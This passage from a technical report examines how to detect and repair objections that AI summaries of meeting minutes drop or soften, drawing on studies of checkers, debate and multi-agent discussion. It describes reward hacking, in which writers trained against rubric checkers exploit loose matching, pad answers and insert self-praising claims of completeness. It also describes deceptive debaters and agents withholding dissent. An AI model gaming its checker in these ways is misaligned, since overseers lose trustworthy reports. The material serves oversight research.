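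Each flag should contain a quotation from the source, the closest passage in the output (or "none"), and a short statement of what the output lost. Searching the source for the quotation, as in the audit of the list, removes invented objections but not trivial ones. Flags can also correctly name what is missing from real documents. The clinical pipeline flagged 45 of 87 commercial scribe notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named the fact that an earlier audit had found missing. The figure of 34 is approximate because Fox and colleagues matched the facts by shared words.

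The following instruction is written for the panel and is untested:

> For each objection on the list, quote where the minutes record it, then quote the words in the output that report it, or write "none". Flag the objection if the output leaves it out or understates its force, certainty, scope or consequences. Do not judge whether the objection is right, and do not raise concerns of your own. If you flag nothing, return an empty list.

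The last sentence matters because a model told to find faults may otherwise invent some. The checker should flag nothing when the output rewords an objection without weakening it, when the member withdrew the objection, or when the objection is as minor as the one about the chart colours. It should also ignore any risk that nobody raised in the meeting, however real, because the output is meant to report the objections made there. When the checker can't tell whether a condition has become a suggestion, it should flag the passage as uncertain if the objection is critical and otherwise let it pass.

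## Testing the checker and acting on its flags

Most of the detection rates so far come from clinical notes, so an organisation can't use them to predict how well a checker will work on its own minutes or reviews. To find out, it can take outputs that are known to be sound, drop or soften one objection in a copy of each, and run the checker on both versions.

### Planting a loss

For the panel, the test could work like this:

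1. A person with the minutes corrects the output until it reports every objection that matters at full strength. This is the sound version.
2. Someone marks every passage in it that states objection B, including indirect mentions such as "the reliability problem".
3. To drop B, they delete those passages and change nothing else.
4. To soften A, they start again from the sound version and replace "will not approve release until the team tests other languages" with "would like the team to test other languages".
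5. As a control, they reword A without weakening it, for example as "is withholding approval until the team tests other languages".
6. A second person confirms that each edit did what it was meant to do.
7. The checker sees each version in a separate call, together with the minutes.

A planted loss should count as detected only if the flag names it, since the checker could flag the output for another reason. A flag on the control in step 5 is a false alarm and suggests that the checker reacts to wording instead of the force of the objection.

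The results for dropped and softened objections need separate totals. If a checker catches 20 of 40 dropped objections and 4 of 40 softened ones, the combined rate is 30%, even though it caught 50% of the dropped objections and only 10% of the softened ones. The comparison is also fairer if the same objection is dropped in one test copy and softened in another, because some objections are easier to notice than others. Fox and colleagues did something similar with 45 facts, removing each one completely in one copy of the note and partly in another.

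### Confirming that nothing remains

Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a clinical fact passed verification. The verifying models checked each edited note on four points. In the 55 failures, the fact was still there in 29, the note no longer read naturally in 28, another fact had disappeared in 18, and some of the deleted text hadn't stated the target fact in 15. Some attempts failed on more than one point. Partial removals, which left a trace on purpose, were easier, and 114 of 151 passed.

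Repeated facts are hard to track even with a careful procedure. One model tried to list every passage that stated each fact, and a second model corrected the list for 23% of the facts. Even then, the verifying models still found more than one mention of the fact in 71 of the 151 partial removals, each of which should have left exactly one.

Whoever verifies that a fact was removed should see only the edited output. When Fox and colleagues also gave the verifying model the transcript, it rejected removals because the fact was still in the transcript, where it always remains. Verifiers also need to look for damaged prose. One deletion left "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling." A checker might flag a note like that for its punctuation and so appear better at finding omissions than it is.

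Fox and colleagues excluded every failed removal, so the remaining pairs tend to involve facts that the note stated only once. A test on minutes would have the same bias, so its results should include the number of rejected edits. Using models to map the facts, edit the notes and verify the edits cost about $197 for 185 usable pairs, or roughly a dollar each, although building the sound notes cost extra.

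A small test can make a checker look better than it is. If a checker flags none of 50 sound outputs, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. The rewritten lookup instruction described earlier gained 0.052 in paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, but the gain disappeared on new ones. Anyone who adjusts a checker on some meetings should therefore test it on different ones, keeping all versions of a meeting's output in the same group.

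### What the rates mean for 1,000 outputs

The value of a flag depends on how many outputs are flawed. The table applies the benchmark rates of the longer pipeline (24.6% detection, 2.7% false alarms) and the evolved prompt (36.9% and 6.2%) to 1,000 outputs.

| Method | Flawed outputs | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Flawed outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 300 | 74 | 19 | 80% | 226 |
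| Pipeline | 50 | 12 | 26 | 32% | 38 |
| Evolved prompt | 300 | 111 | 43 | 72% | 189 |
| Evolved prompt | 50 | 18 | 59 | 24% | 32 |

If 300 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, the pipeline correctly flags about 74 (300 × 0.246) and wrongly flags about 19 (700 × 0.027). If only 50 are flawed, about two in three of its flags are wrong. Most flags are wrong when the share of flawed outputs is below the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and detection rates. That threshold is about 10% for the pipeline and 14% for the evolved prompt.

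The share of outputs that lose an important objection is unknown. The clinical audits offer little guidance, because their results depend so much on the standard of review. In a sample of notes from *One note in three*, the share with at least one failure ranged from 27.8% under a strict instruction to 96.5% under a lenient one. An organisation should therefore write down what counts as a lost objection, then have people compare a random sample of its outputs with their sources. Counting the checker's flags won't give the true share, because the checker misses so many losses.

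### From planted losses to real notes

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on the 261 notes from commercial scribes, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had passed the earlier audit.

| Method and cut-off | Benchmark detection | Benchmark false alarms | Real-note detection | Real-note false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
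| Evolved prompt, score below 10 | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Evolved prompt, score below 8 | Not reported | Not reported | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Both detection and false alarms rose because real notes leave out more than benchmark notes. The pipeline checked about 37 facts per note in both sets, but it marked an average of 2.0 as absent from each real note and 1.1 from each benchmark note. When more facts are missing, a critical one is more likely to be among them. The evolved prompt gave a perfect score to only 55.8% of the real notes in which the audit had found no errors, so its original cut-off of 10 no longer worked.

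If 50 of 1,000 outputs were flawed, the pipeline would raise about 26 correct flags and 213 false ones at the rates measured on real notes. Fox and colleagues didn't try another severity threshold for the pipeline on these notes, so no setting has been shown to keep its false alarm rate on them at or below 10%.

The new cut-off for the evolved prompt looks more useful, but the researchers chose it using the same notes they measured it on, so it may do worse on new ones. At the original cut-off, false alarms ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products. A cut-off that suits one writer may therefore be useless for another, so it makes sense to set it again whenever the writer, the checker or the kind of source changes.

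The false-alarm rates on real notes are upper limits on how often the checkers were wrong, because some flags counted as false are probably correct. The earlier audit applied a strict standard, so a note in which it found nothing could still be missing something. Many of the correct flags may not be useful, though, because they may concern facts that the note could fairly leave out.

To set its own threshold, an organisation first has people compare a batch of outputs with their sources and label the ones that preserve the objections. The checker then scores the batch, and the organisation picks the cut-off that catches the most dropped or softened objections without exceeding an acceptable false-alarm rate. A second labelled batch shows whether the detection and false-alarm rates hold for new outputs.

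A more formal method is conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to keep the average of a chosen loss below a target. The loss could be the share of an output's lost objections that go unflagged. With n labelled outputs and a loss between 0 and 1, the cut-off has to satisfy:

(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

For a target of 10% and 99 labelled outputs, the average loss on those outputs can be at most 9/99, or 9.1%. The guarantee holds on average, and only if new outputs resemble the labelled ones. It doesn't limit false alarms, so the cut-off that meets the target could flag nearly everything. *CARE* (2026) applies this family of methods to medical summaries and flags individual sentences for review, because rejecting a whole draft over one doubtful claim would waste the rest.

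### Restoring an objection

The person reviewing a flag should see its quotations from the source and the output side by side. If the flag is right, the reviewer or the writer restores the objection, and the checker runs again.

*LongSumEval* (2026) uses separate repair prompts for missing and incorrect content. The prompt for missing content lists the questions the summary doesn't answer and instructs the model to add the answers from the source while preserving the quality of the existing text. The feedback on incorrect content supplies the correct fact. *ReFeed* (2025) has the model reason about each piece of feedback and suggest a fix before rewriting. That order seems sensible when the checker is often wrong.

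The most relevant figures on restoring lost content come from how Fox and colleagues prepared their sound notes. After an audit of the 98 clinician-written notes, a model corrected the material discrepancies with as few edits as possible. Only 37 notes passed the next check. Another 44 passed after a second round of corrections, and 17 still failed. The notes needed an average of 16 to 19 edits each, so restoring one objection should be easier, but one round of repair isn't always enough.

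Research on invented or altered content supports the same conclusion. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) describes a loop in which one model criticises a summary and another edits it. Many summaries needed more than one pass, and faithfulness kept improving for up to four rounds. The experiments used no summaries written by large language models, and they measured whether the source supported the summary, which gives little evidence about lost objections.

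Repair can also do harm if the feedback is wrong. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) gives an example from a summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. The checking system retrieved a link that described Sauron as master of the Ring and wrongly reported that he already owned it. Later rounds corrected the judgement, but a process that stopped after one round could have put the mistake into the summary. In the technical-writing experiment described earlier, one reviewer recommended cutting necessary parts, and revision made the documents less complete.

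For the panel, the repaired output might read: "One member will not approve release until the team runs refusal tests in other languages. Errors on long tasks rose from 4% to 9%. Three days of adversarial testing cannot support the claim of 'no serious problems', and the benefit estimate is probably too high." The claim that the panel supported release is gone. The second check should look for several things:

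- whether the repair restored each flagged objection at its original strength
- whether the output still contains every other objection, because a writer with a word limit may cut C to make room for B
- whether the minutes support each new sentence, because the writer could turn the rise on long tasks into a rise on all tasks

An ordinary diff program can show which sentences changed between the two drafts, so a person has to read only those. After two failed repairs, it is probably better for that person to write the missing sentence than to ask the model again.

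### When the writer and checker disagree

The model that wrote the output may reject a flag on the grounds that the output already contains the objection or that the objection doesn't matter. A quotation from the output can settle whether the objection is there. Neither model is well placed to decide whether the objection matters or is worded strongly enough.

A third model could break the tie, as in *One note in three*, but there the arrangement made little difference. On a sample of notes, the stricter reviewer alone found errors in 27.8%, and adding the second reviewer and the tie-break raised this by one percentage point. The more lenient reviewer alone, under the same instruction, found errors in 54.8%. So the choice of deciding model can matter more than having a vote.

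People disagree about flags too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated checker's flags were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A written standard should help, as it did with the severity grades, but some disputes will remain.

For meeting minutes, the member who raised the objection can best judge whether the output represents it fairly. The person responsible for the decision can then judge how prominent it should be. If neither is available and the objection is critical, it is safest to include the quotation from the source, because wrongly leaving it out could change the decision, while an unnecessary quotation takes only a few seconds to read.

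### How people may misuse the check

The clinical experiments tested checkers and did not follow the people who would receive the flags, so most claims about how those people would behave are expectations. The most obvious risk is that they will stop reading the flags. If 5% of outputs were flawed and the pipeline performed as it did on real notes, about eight in nine flags would be false. Showing critical objections first and keeping peripheral ones out of the queue would help, as would tracking how often people dismiss a flag without opening the source.

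A writer that has to satisfy the checker may include every objection. If a meeting's minutes contain 30 objections and four of them bear on the decision, an output that restores all 30 could hide those four as effectively as one that drops them. Only critical objections, and perhaps supporting ones, should trigger a repair. The rest can go in a separate list that the output links to.

False balance is a related risk. Suppose eleven of twelve members approved a release without conditions and one objected on four grounds. An output with one sentence of approval and four of criticism would pass every lookup, but a reader might conclude that the panel was divided. The output should give the numbers on each side where the minutes record them.

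Readers may also mistake the absence of a flag for proof that nothing is missing, when it is only weak reassurance. In the example with 300 flawed outputs, the pipeline leaves 907 outputs unflagged, and 226 of them (25%) are flawed, compared with 30% without any check. Human review doesn't guarantee completeness either. According to Fox and colleagues, clinicians in the *CARE* study found only 50.4% of omissions, even with the source document beside them.

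Williams describes a similar problem in the New York courts. The rules require lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, but nobody has good evidence of how often such reviews catch errors, and training and checklists take the place of that evidence. An organisation that makes a checker compulsory without measuring its accuracy would also be substituting procedure for evidence. The checker's result should list the objections it looked for and state how often it misses objections that were deliberately dropped or softened to test it, instead of showing a green tick.

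### Training the writer against the checker

A developer could go further and train the writer to satisfy the checker using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well. The experimental evidence that this can go wrong comes from models that answer medical and scientific questions, so applying it to summaries of objections is an inference.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer questions while a checking model marked each answer against a checklist. At regular intervals, three frontier models marked the same answers against the same checklist, but their marks were not used in training. The researchers calculated what share of the items newly credited by the checker, weighted by importance, all three frontier models rejected. For example, if the checker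 newly credited 20 equally important items and all three frontier models rejected the same 13, the share would be 65%.

With a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger checker helped a great deal but still gave some undeserved credit.

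The undeserved credits fell into three groups. A writer trained to report objections could plausibly exploit these as well. The examples from the panel are invented.

| What the checker accepted | Share of undeserved credits | How this might look for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a requirement that had several parts | 36.0% | The output mentions English-only tests but not the withheld approval |
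| Content that the answer never stated | 34.6% | The output says the panel "discussed test results", and the checker infers the rise in errors |
| A match that was too loose | 29.4% | "Suggested broader language testing" gets credit for objection A |

The weak checker gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same.

A checklist can reward bad answers even when the checker applies it correctly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical checklists raised a model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long. In one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

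This happened partly because the reward was a weighted sum, so a model could make up for missing something important by adding easier items. When the researchers edited answers from the untrained model, naming another relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A writer rewarded this way could drop the condition from objection A and recover the points by mentioning the chart colours.

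One remedy is to give credit for a group of items only when the output includes all of them. Suppose objection A has three equally weighted parts: the tests ran only in English, one member is withholding approval, and that member wants tests in other languages first. An output that includes only the first part earns a third of the credit if the parts are scored separately and none if they are grouped. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost quality. A fuller version, which also withheld credit when an output had a specified failure such as delaying urgent care, raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

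Cutting the answers by 42% barely changed their score on the criteria physicians wrote, so length alone didn't explain the damage. Not every kind of training did harm. When two other models compared answers without a checklist, they preferred the untrained model on medical questions but almost always preferred the trained one on writing tasks. Models did all the marking, even on the physicians' criteria, so the direction of the damage is more certain than its size.

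Trained models can also learn to praise their own work. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a model trained on a standard reward score added long explanations and self-justifications to its creative writing, averaging 417 units of length compared with 58 for a model trained by a different method. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model re-marked answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the checklist, with instructions to ignore those claims and quote supporting text for every content item it accepted. The equivalent claim in minutes would be a sentence such as "This summary fully reflects all dissenting views," which should earn no credit.

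Changing the checklist during training may make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at every step. For objections, this would stop the writer from relying on a fixed set of phrases, though nobody seems to have tested it for that purpose.

Repeated revision could cause a milder version of the same problem without any training. If a program keeps requesting new drafts until one passes, it selects drafts that the checker accepts, including any that pass by mistake. At least one other checker, or a regular sample of human comparisons, should be kept out of the revision loop. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak checker's scores kept rising until near the end of training, but the model's performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

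## How source checking relates to debate and other oversight by several models

Source checking is one of several ways to use one model to help people supervise another. The best known is debate, in which two models argue against each other in front of a judge who may know much less than they do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided.

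In debate, two models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. During training, one model's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

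In their example, two models debate where to go on holiday, and one answers "Alaska". A person who sees only that answer can't tell whether there is a better one. The other model proposes Bali. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure, because the judge may have forgotten about the passport or never heard of the expedited service.

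The paper's only experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a six-pixel debate. Accuracy after the debate fell to 74.4% when the program arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to commit to one in advance. A model that has written a summary is similarly committed, because it can't change the text when a checker challenges it.

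### Judges who cannot read the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science-fiction stories, typically about 7,000 tokens long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Each debate had three rounds, and a program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

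| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

People who read the stories for an earlier study scored 89%. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator without a time limit had answered correctly, so those readers would probably have scored higher on them. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the model judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

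*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. On tasks where only the debaters could read a text, judges did better with debate than when answering alone, but no better than when they could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

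Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer to a judge with one adviser. A manager who reads only the panel's output is in a similar position. The paper also reports that in an earlier experiment with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Leaving out objection B also hides relevant evidence from the manager, whether or not the writer intended it.

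Judges in the experiments by Khan and Kenton chose between two answers, so we can only infer how the results apply to omissions in a summary. The results do suggest that the judge should read the source whenever it can. Minutes are usually short enough for the judge to read, which removes the main reason for using debate.

Later work trained the debaters, as Irving and colleagues had intended. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training made judges more accurate. It also describes a problem from earlier experiments: debaters on the wrong side built long, complicated arguments that their opponents couldn't refute briefly. An omission is easier to expose than such an argument, because one quotation from the minutes is enough to show that someone raised the point.

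### Critiques of summaries

The experiment closest to source checking did not use debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries and tested whether its criticisms helped people find flaws. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One summary described a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

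People had access to the passage and wrote as many criticisms of the summary as they could. Some of them also saw eight criticisms from the model. They found fault with 54% of the model-written summaries without this help and 78% with it. To test whether people were just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged a similar share of the criticisms valid, 73% of those made without help and 71% of those made with it.

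Most of the model's criticisms concerned missing content, but this may not conflict with the poor results of open checks. Saunders and colleagues counted how many criticisms people found useful, not how many omissions the model missed, and the largest increase was in minor criticisms. The requests were also narrow. A model told that a summary should describe the setting has some idea of what to look for, whereas "is anything important missing?" gives it little guidance. The hidden flaws weren't necessarily omissions, so 45% is not an estimate of how many dropped objections people would find with a model's help.

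Saunders and colleagues also found that a model may detect that a summary is flawed without being able to state the flaw. They had the model write two summaries for the same request and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model rated as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries, people judged how valid and serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism. The model's ratings led to better choices than its criticisms, and this gap was no smaller in larger models. However, the criticisms led to better choices on two of the four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension.

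The researchers suggest that models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms, although the ratings may also reflect something irrelevant, such as writing style. The models are from 2022, and the gap between their knowledge and their criticisms may have changed since. If it persists, a checker could give the panel's output a low score and still return no flags. It would then make sense to send that output to a person who can read the minutes, instead of treating the empty list as a pass.

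### How the two methods settle a dispute

Debate and source checking both set one model against another's work, but they differ in ways that matter for omissions.

| | Debate | Source checking |
|---|---|---|
| What settles a dispute | The judge's view of who argued better | Quotations from the source and the output |
| Who has a reason to name an omission | The opponent, who can win by doing so | The checker, because its instructions say to |
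| What the judge can read | Often only the debate and the quoted passages | The whole source and the whole output |
| When the process stops | After a set number of rounds, or when one side has no useful reply | When every objection on the list has a verdict |

Quotations don't always settle whether the output states an objection strongly enough, so a source check sometimes needs a judge too. It helps to have judges state probabilities, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes, so that they can report low confidence when a debate hasn't helped them.

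A source check can finish with a verdict on every item and still miss an objection that the extractor never listed. A debate has no list, so the opponent can raise an objection the extractor would have overlooked, but it can also raise risks that nobody mentioned in the meeting. To prevent this, a debate about the panel's output would need a rule that every complaint must quote the minutes.

### An opponent who gains by naming omissions

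An open check works poorly partly because a reviewer can't report a missing item without first thinking of it. Debate gives that job to an opponent who benefits from doing it. For the panel, the argument runs as follows:

1. The judge may not notice that B is missing, but can easily check the claim that it is.
2. The opponent wins if it names a serious omission, so it has a reason to search the minutes for one.
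3. When the opponent names B, the judge has a closed question to answer.
4. A writer trained against such an opponent learns to include B from the start.

Irving and colleagues describe a form of debate in which one model summarises the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. They expect it to work when the pieces of evidence combine as simply as numbers in a sum, but are unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

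Their notation shows how this relates to an item-by-item check. They write a debate of two moves as:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

For the panel, q is the minutes, x is the output, y is an objection in the minutes, and H is the judge's verdict that x reports y fairly. The formula means that there is an output x for which the judge accepts the treatment of every objection y. An item-by-item check goes through each y on its list, while a debate tests only the y that the opponent thinks will do the most damage. If a strong opponent can't find an objection that the output mishandles, that is some evidence that there are none.

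On objection B, the opponent could open by pointing out that the minutes record errors on long tasks rising "from 4% to 9%" and that the output does not mention this. The writer can't quote a passage that reports the rise, so it can only argue that the rise doesn't matter. A judge who knows that the manager is deciding on a release should reject that argument. The debate has then found B without anyone listing the objections first.

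However, an opponent needs only one flaw to win. It would probably open with A, since a member's unmet condition for approval is more damaging than an error rate, and the debate could end before anyone mentioned B. Irving and colleagues intend debates to work this way, because following a single line of argument keeps them short. To recover every lost objection, an organisation would have to repeat the debate after each correction or reward the opponent for every loss it documents. The second option would make the opponent do much the same work as an item-by-item checker.

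The opponent's incentive also comes from training. A model that is only prompted to win gains nothing by naming B, so the benefit depends on how well it follows the prompt.

The method fails if the writer and the opponent have the same blind spot, because neither will mention B to the judge. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same model for both, which makes a shared blind spot more likely. Choosing models from different companies may only partly solve this, because such models often make the same errors.

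When the judge can't read the minutes, a verified quotation still proves that B is in them, but the writer could reply that the team later explained the rise and nobody pursued it. Requiring the writer to quote that explanation would expose an invented one. If the explanation is real, the judge has to decide whether it settled the matter, which may depend on an hour of discussion that the judge can't see.

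The opponent may also concede, as the critic did in the code-review experiment by Qiu and Gill. Khan and colleagues prevented this by assigning each debater an answer to defend. For summaries, this would require the opponent to attack every output, including sound ones, and the judge to reject many bad complaints. Training doesn't necessarily prevent conceding. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest and lose the ability to point out lies, then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

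### Dissent that never reaches the record

Many systems described as "multi-agent debate" don't assign any model to argue against the others. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the majority answer becomes the result. Results are mixed on whether this helps. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues in which debate was no more accurate than independent answers combined by the same method.

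Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical explanation for the disagreement. Each model, or agent, has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of the others. The explanation uses four quantities:

- c, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer.
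- a, the internalisation rate, is the chance that an agent who does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- ρ measures how readily an agent who states its own answer reconsiders it when others disagree. The chance of reconsidering is ρ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
- r is the chance that an agent who reconsiders ends up with the right answer.

The net correction rate is γ = ρ(2r − 1). This is the rate of changes to the right answer, ρr, minus the rate of changes to the wrong one, ρ(1 − r).

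Suppose that almost every agent is wrong. An agent with the right answer either withholds it and may abandon it, which removes right answers at a rate of c × a, or states it and may persuade others, which adds them at a net rate of (1 − c) × γ. The right answer spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, then γ = 0.6 and c* = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. When agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the gain is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the minority can win the others over. When they withhold it 70% of the time, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, and the right answer dies out.

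Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine language models on a simulated hiring panel of five agents. The agents had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. A shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also held one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so each of them saw four findings for the weaker candidate against three for the stronger and chose wrongly. Pooling all the private findings would have revealed the better candidate. In each of three rounds, every agent gave a public answer and could share one finding. It also gave a private answer in a separate call.

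As the model predicts, discussion improved accuracy less when the withholding rate was further above c*. The pattern also held on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a fourth. Telling agents to value cohesion increased withholding, and telling them to answer honestly reduced it. In tests on four of the models, replacing every public answer with the majority's nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Replacing each one with the agent's private answer helped only gpt-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

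That last result suggests that "withholding" often isn't concealment. The measure counts every case in which an agent publicly gives the majority's answer after privately preferring another, even if it switched because of new evidence. The private answer is also only a reply to a different prompt, and Mansuri and colleagues don't claim that it shows what a model believes. Groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the formula predicts, mainly when an agent shared a decisive finding. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking set-ups than for predicting whether a particular group will recover.

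Discussion between agents was more useful with reasoning turned off in all six models the researchers compared. With reasoning on, agents adopted the majority's answer at least as readily and corrected errors less often. Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own answer. The advice to turn reasoning on for a checker is consistent with these results, because a checker works alone with the source and has no majority to follow.

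Source checking can't restore dissent that never entered the record. If the member who holds objection A keeps quiet or mentions it only in the corridor, the minutes will contain four objections, and an output that reports those four will pass the check.

Organisations can try to get more dissent into the source before anyone summarises it. If the panel is made up of AI agents, a program could ask each one for a private answer after every round, as Mansuri and colleagues did, and add the answers to the transcript. If the panel members are people, they could submit written objections before the discussion starts. Neither step has been tested as an aid to source checking, and models' private answers would often match their public ones.

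### Deciding when the minority is right

Minority Sentinel tries to recover correct answers that were outvoted. He et al. had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions and debate them for two rounds. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions. Choosing the minority's answer whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

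A small decision-tree program uses the debate log to estimate whether the minority is right. Its 22 features include whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. The program overturned the majority 48 times, correctly in 39 cases and wrongly in 9. The net gain was (39 − 9)/1,754, or 1.71 percentage points.

Even that modest gain may be overstated. He and colleagues used the same predictions to set a separate cut-off for each of six question sets and to measure the gain, and they warn that this risks overfitting. The best single cut-off gave a gain of 1.08 points. GPT-4o did worse when it read the debates and decided for itself. It overturned 70 wrong majorities but also 94 right ones, for a net loss of 1.37 points.

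A writer reporting a discussion can give both the majority's answer and the minority's instead of choosing between them. Across the 686 splits, that would have preserved all 175 correct minority answers, along with 511 wrong ones. Readers would have more to read, but they could judge the dissent for themselves. A source checker only has to confirm that the report includes the dissent, which is much easier than deciding who is right.

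### What a faithful output can establish

A source checker tests whether the output is faithful to the record, not whether the objections are right. If a faulty test produced the 9% error rate, objection B is mistaken, but an output presented as an account of the meeting should still include it, along with any correction in the minutes.

Debate is better suited to judging whether an objection is right. Once the output reports objection C properly, two models could argue over whether three days of adversarial testing can support "no serious problems", and the manager could judge the argument with the test reports at hand. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when everyone had the same information, which suggests that this would help only somewhat. Still, the manager can't start that debate without knowing that someone raised C.

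The minutes may also be incomplete, even if the output matches them. The person taking them may have left out an objection, or the panel may have overlooked a risk. A recording can reveal gaps in the minutes, but someone has to examine the customer-service model itself to find a risk the panel overlooked.

These limits matter more when information from a meeting passes through several models before reaching the person who decides. One model might write minutes from a recording, another summarise them, and a third combine summaries from several panels into a report for a board. If each step independently keeps an objection 90% of the time, about 73% (0.9³) of objections reach the board. Checking each text only against the one before it can miss the loss, because if the minutes omit B, the summary and the board report can still match their immediate sources. Comparing the board report with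 the recordings would find the omission, but would take much more work.

Objections can also be lost when another model summarizes the checker's report. Suppose the checker returns four flags for the panel's output, and another model condenses them for the manager into "some testing concerns could be clearer". That sentence drops B and softens A and C again. A program should pass the flags to the manager unchanged, with their quotations.
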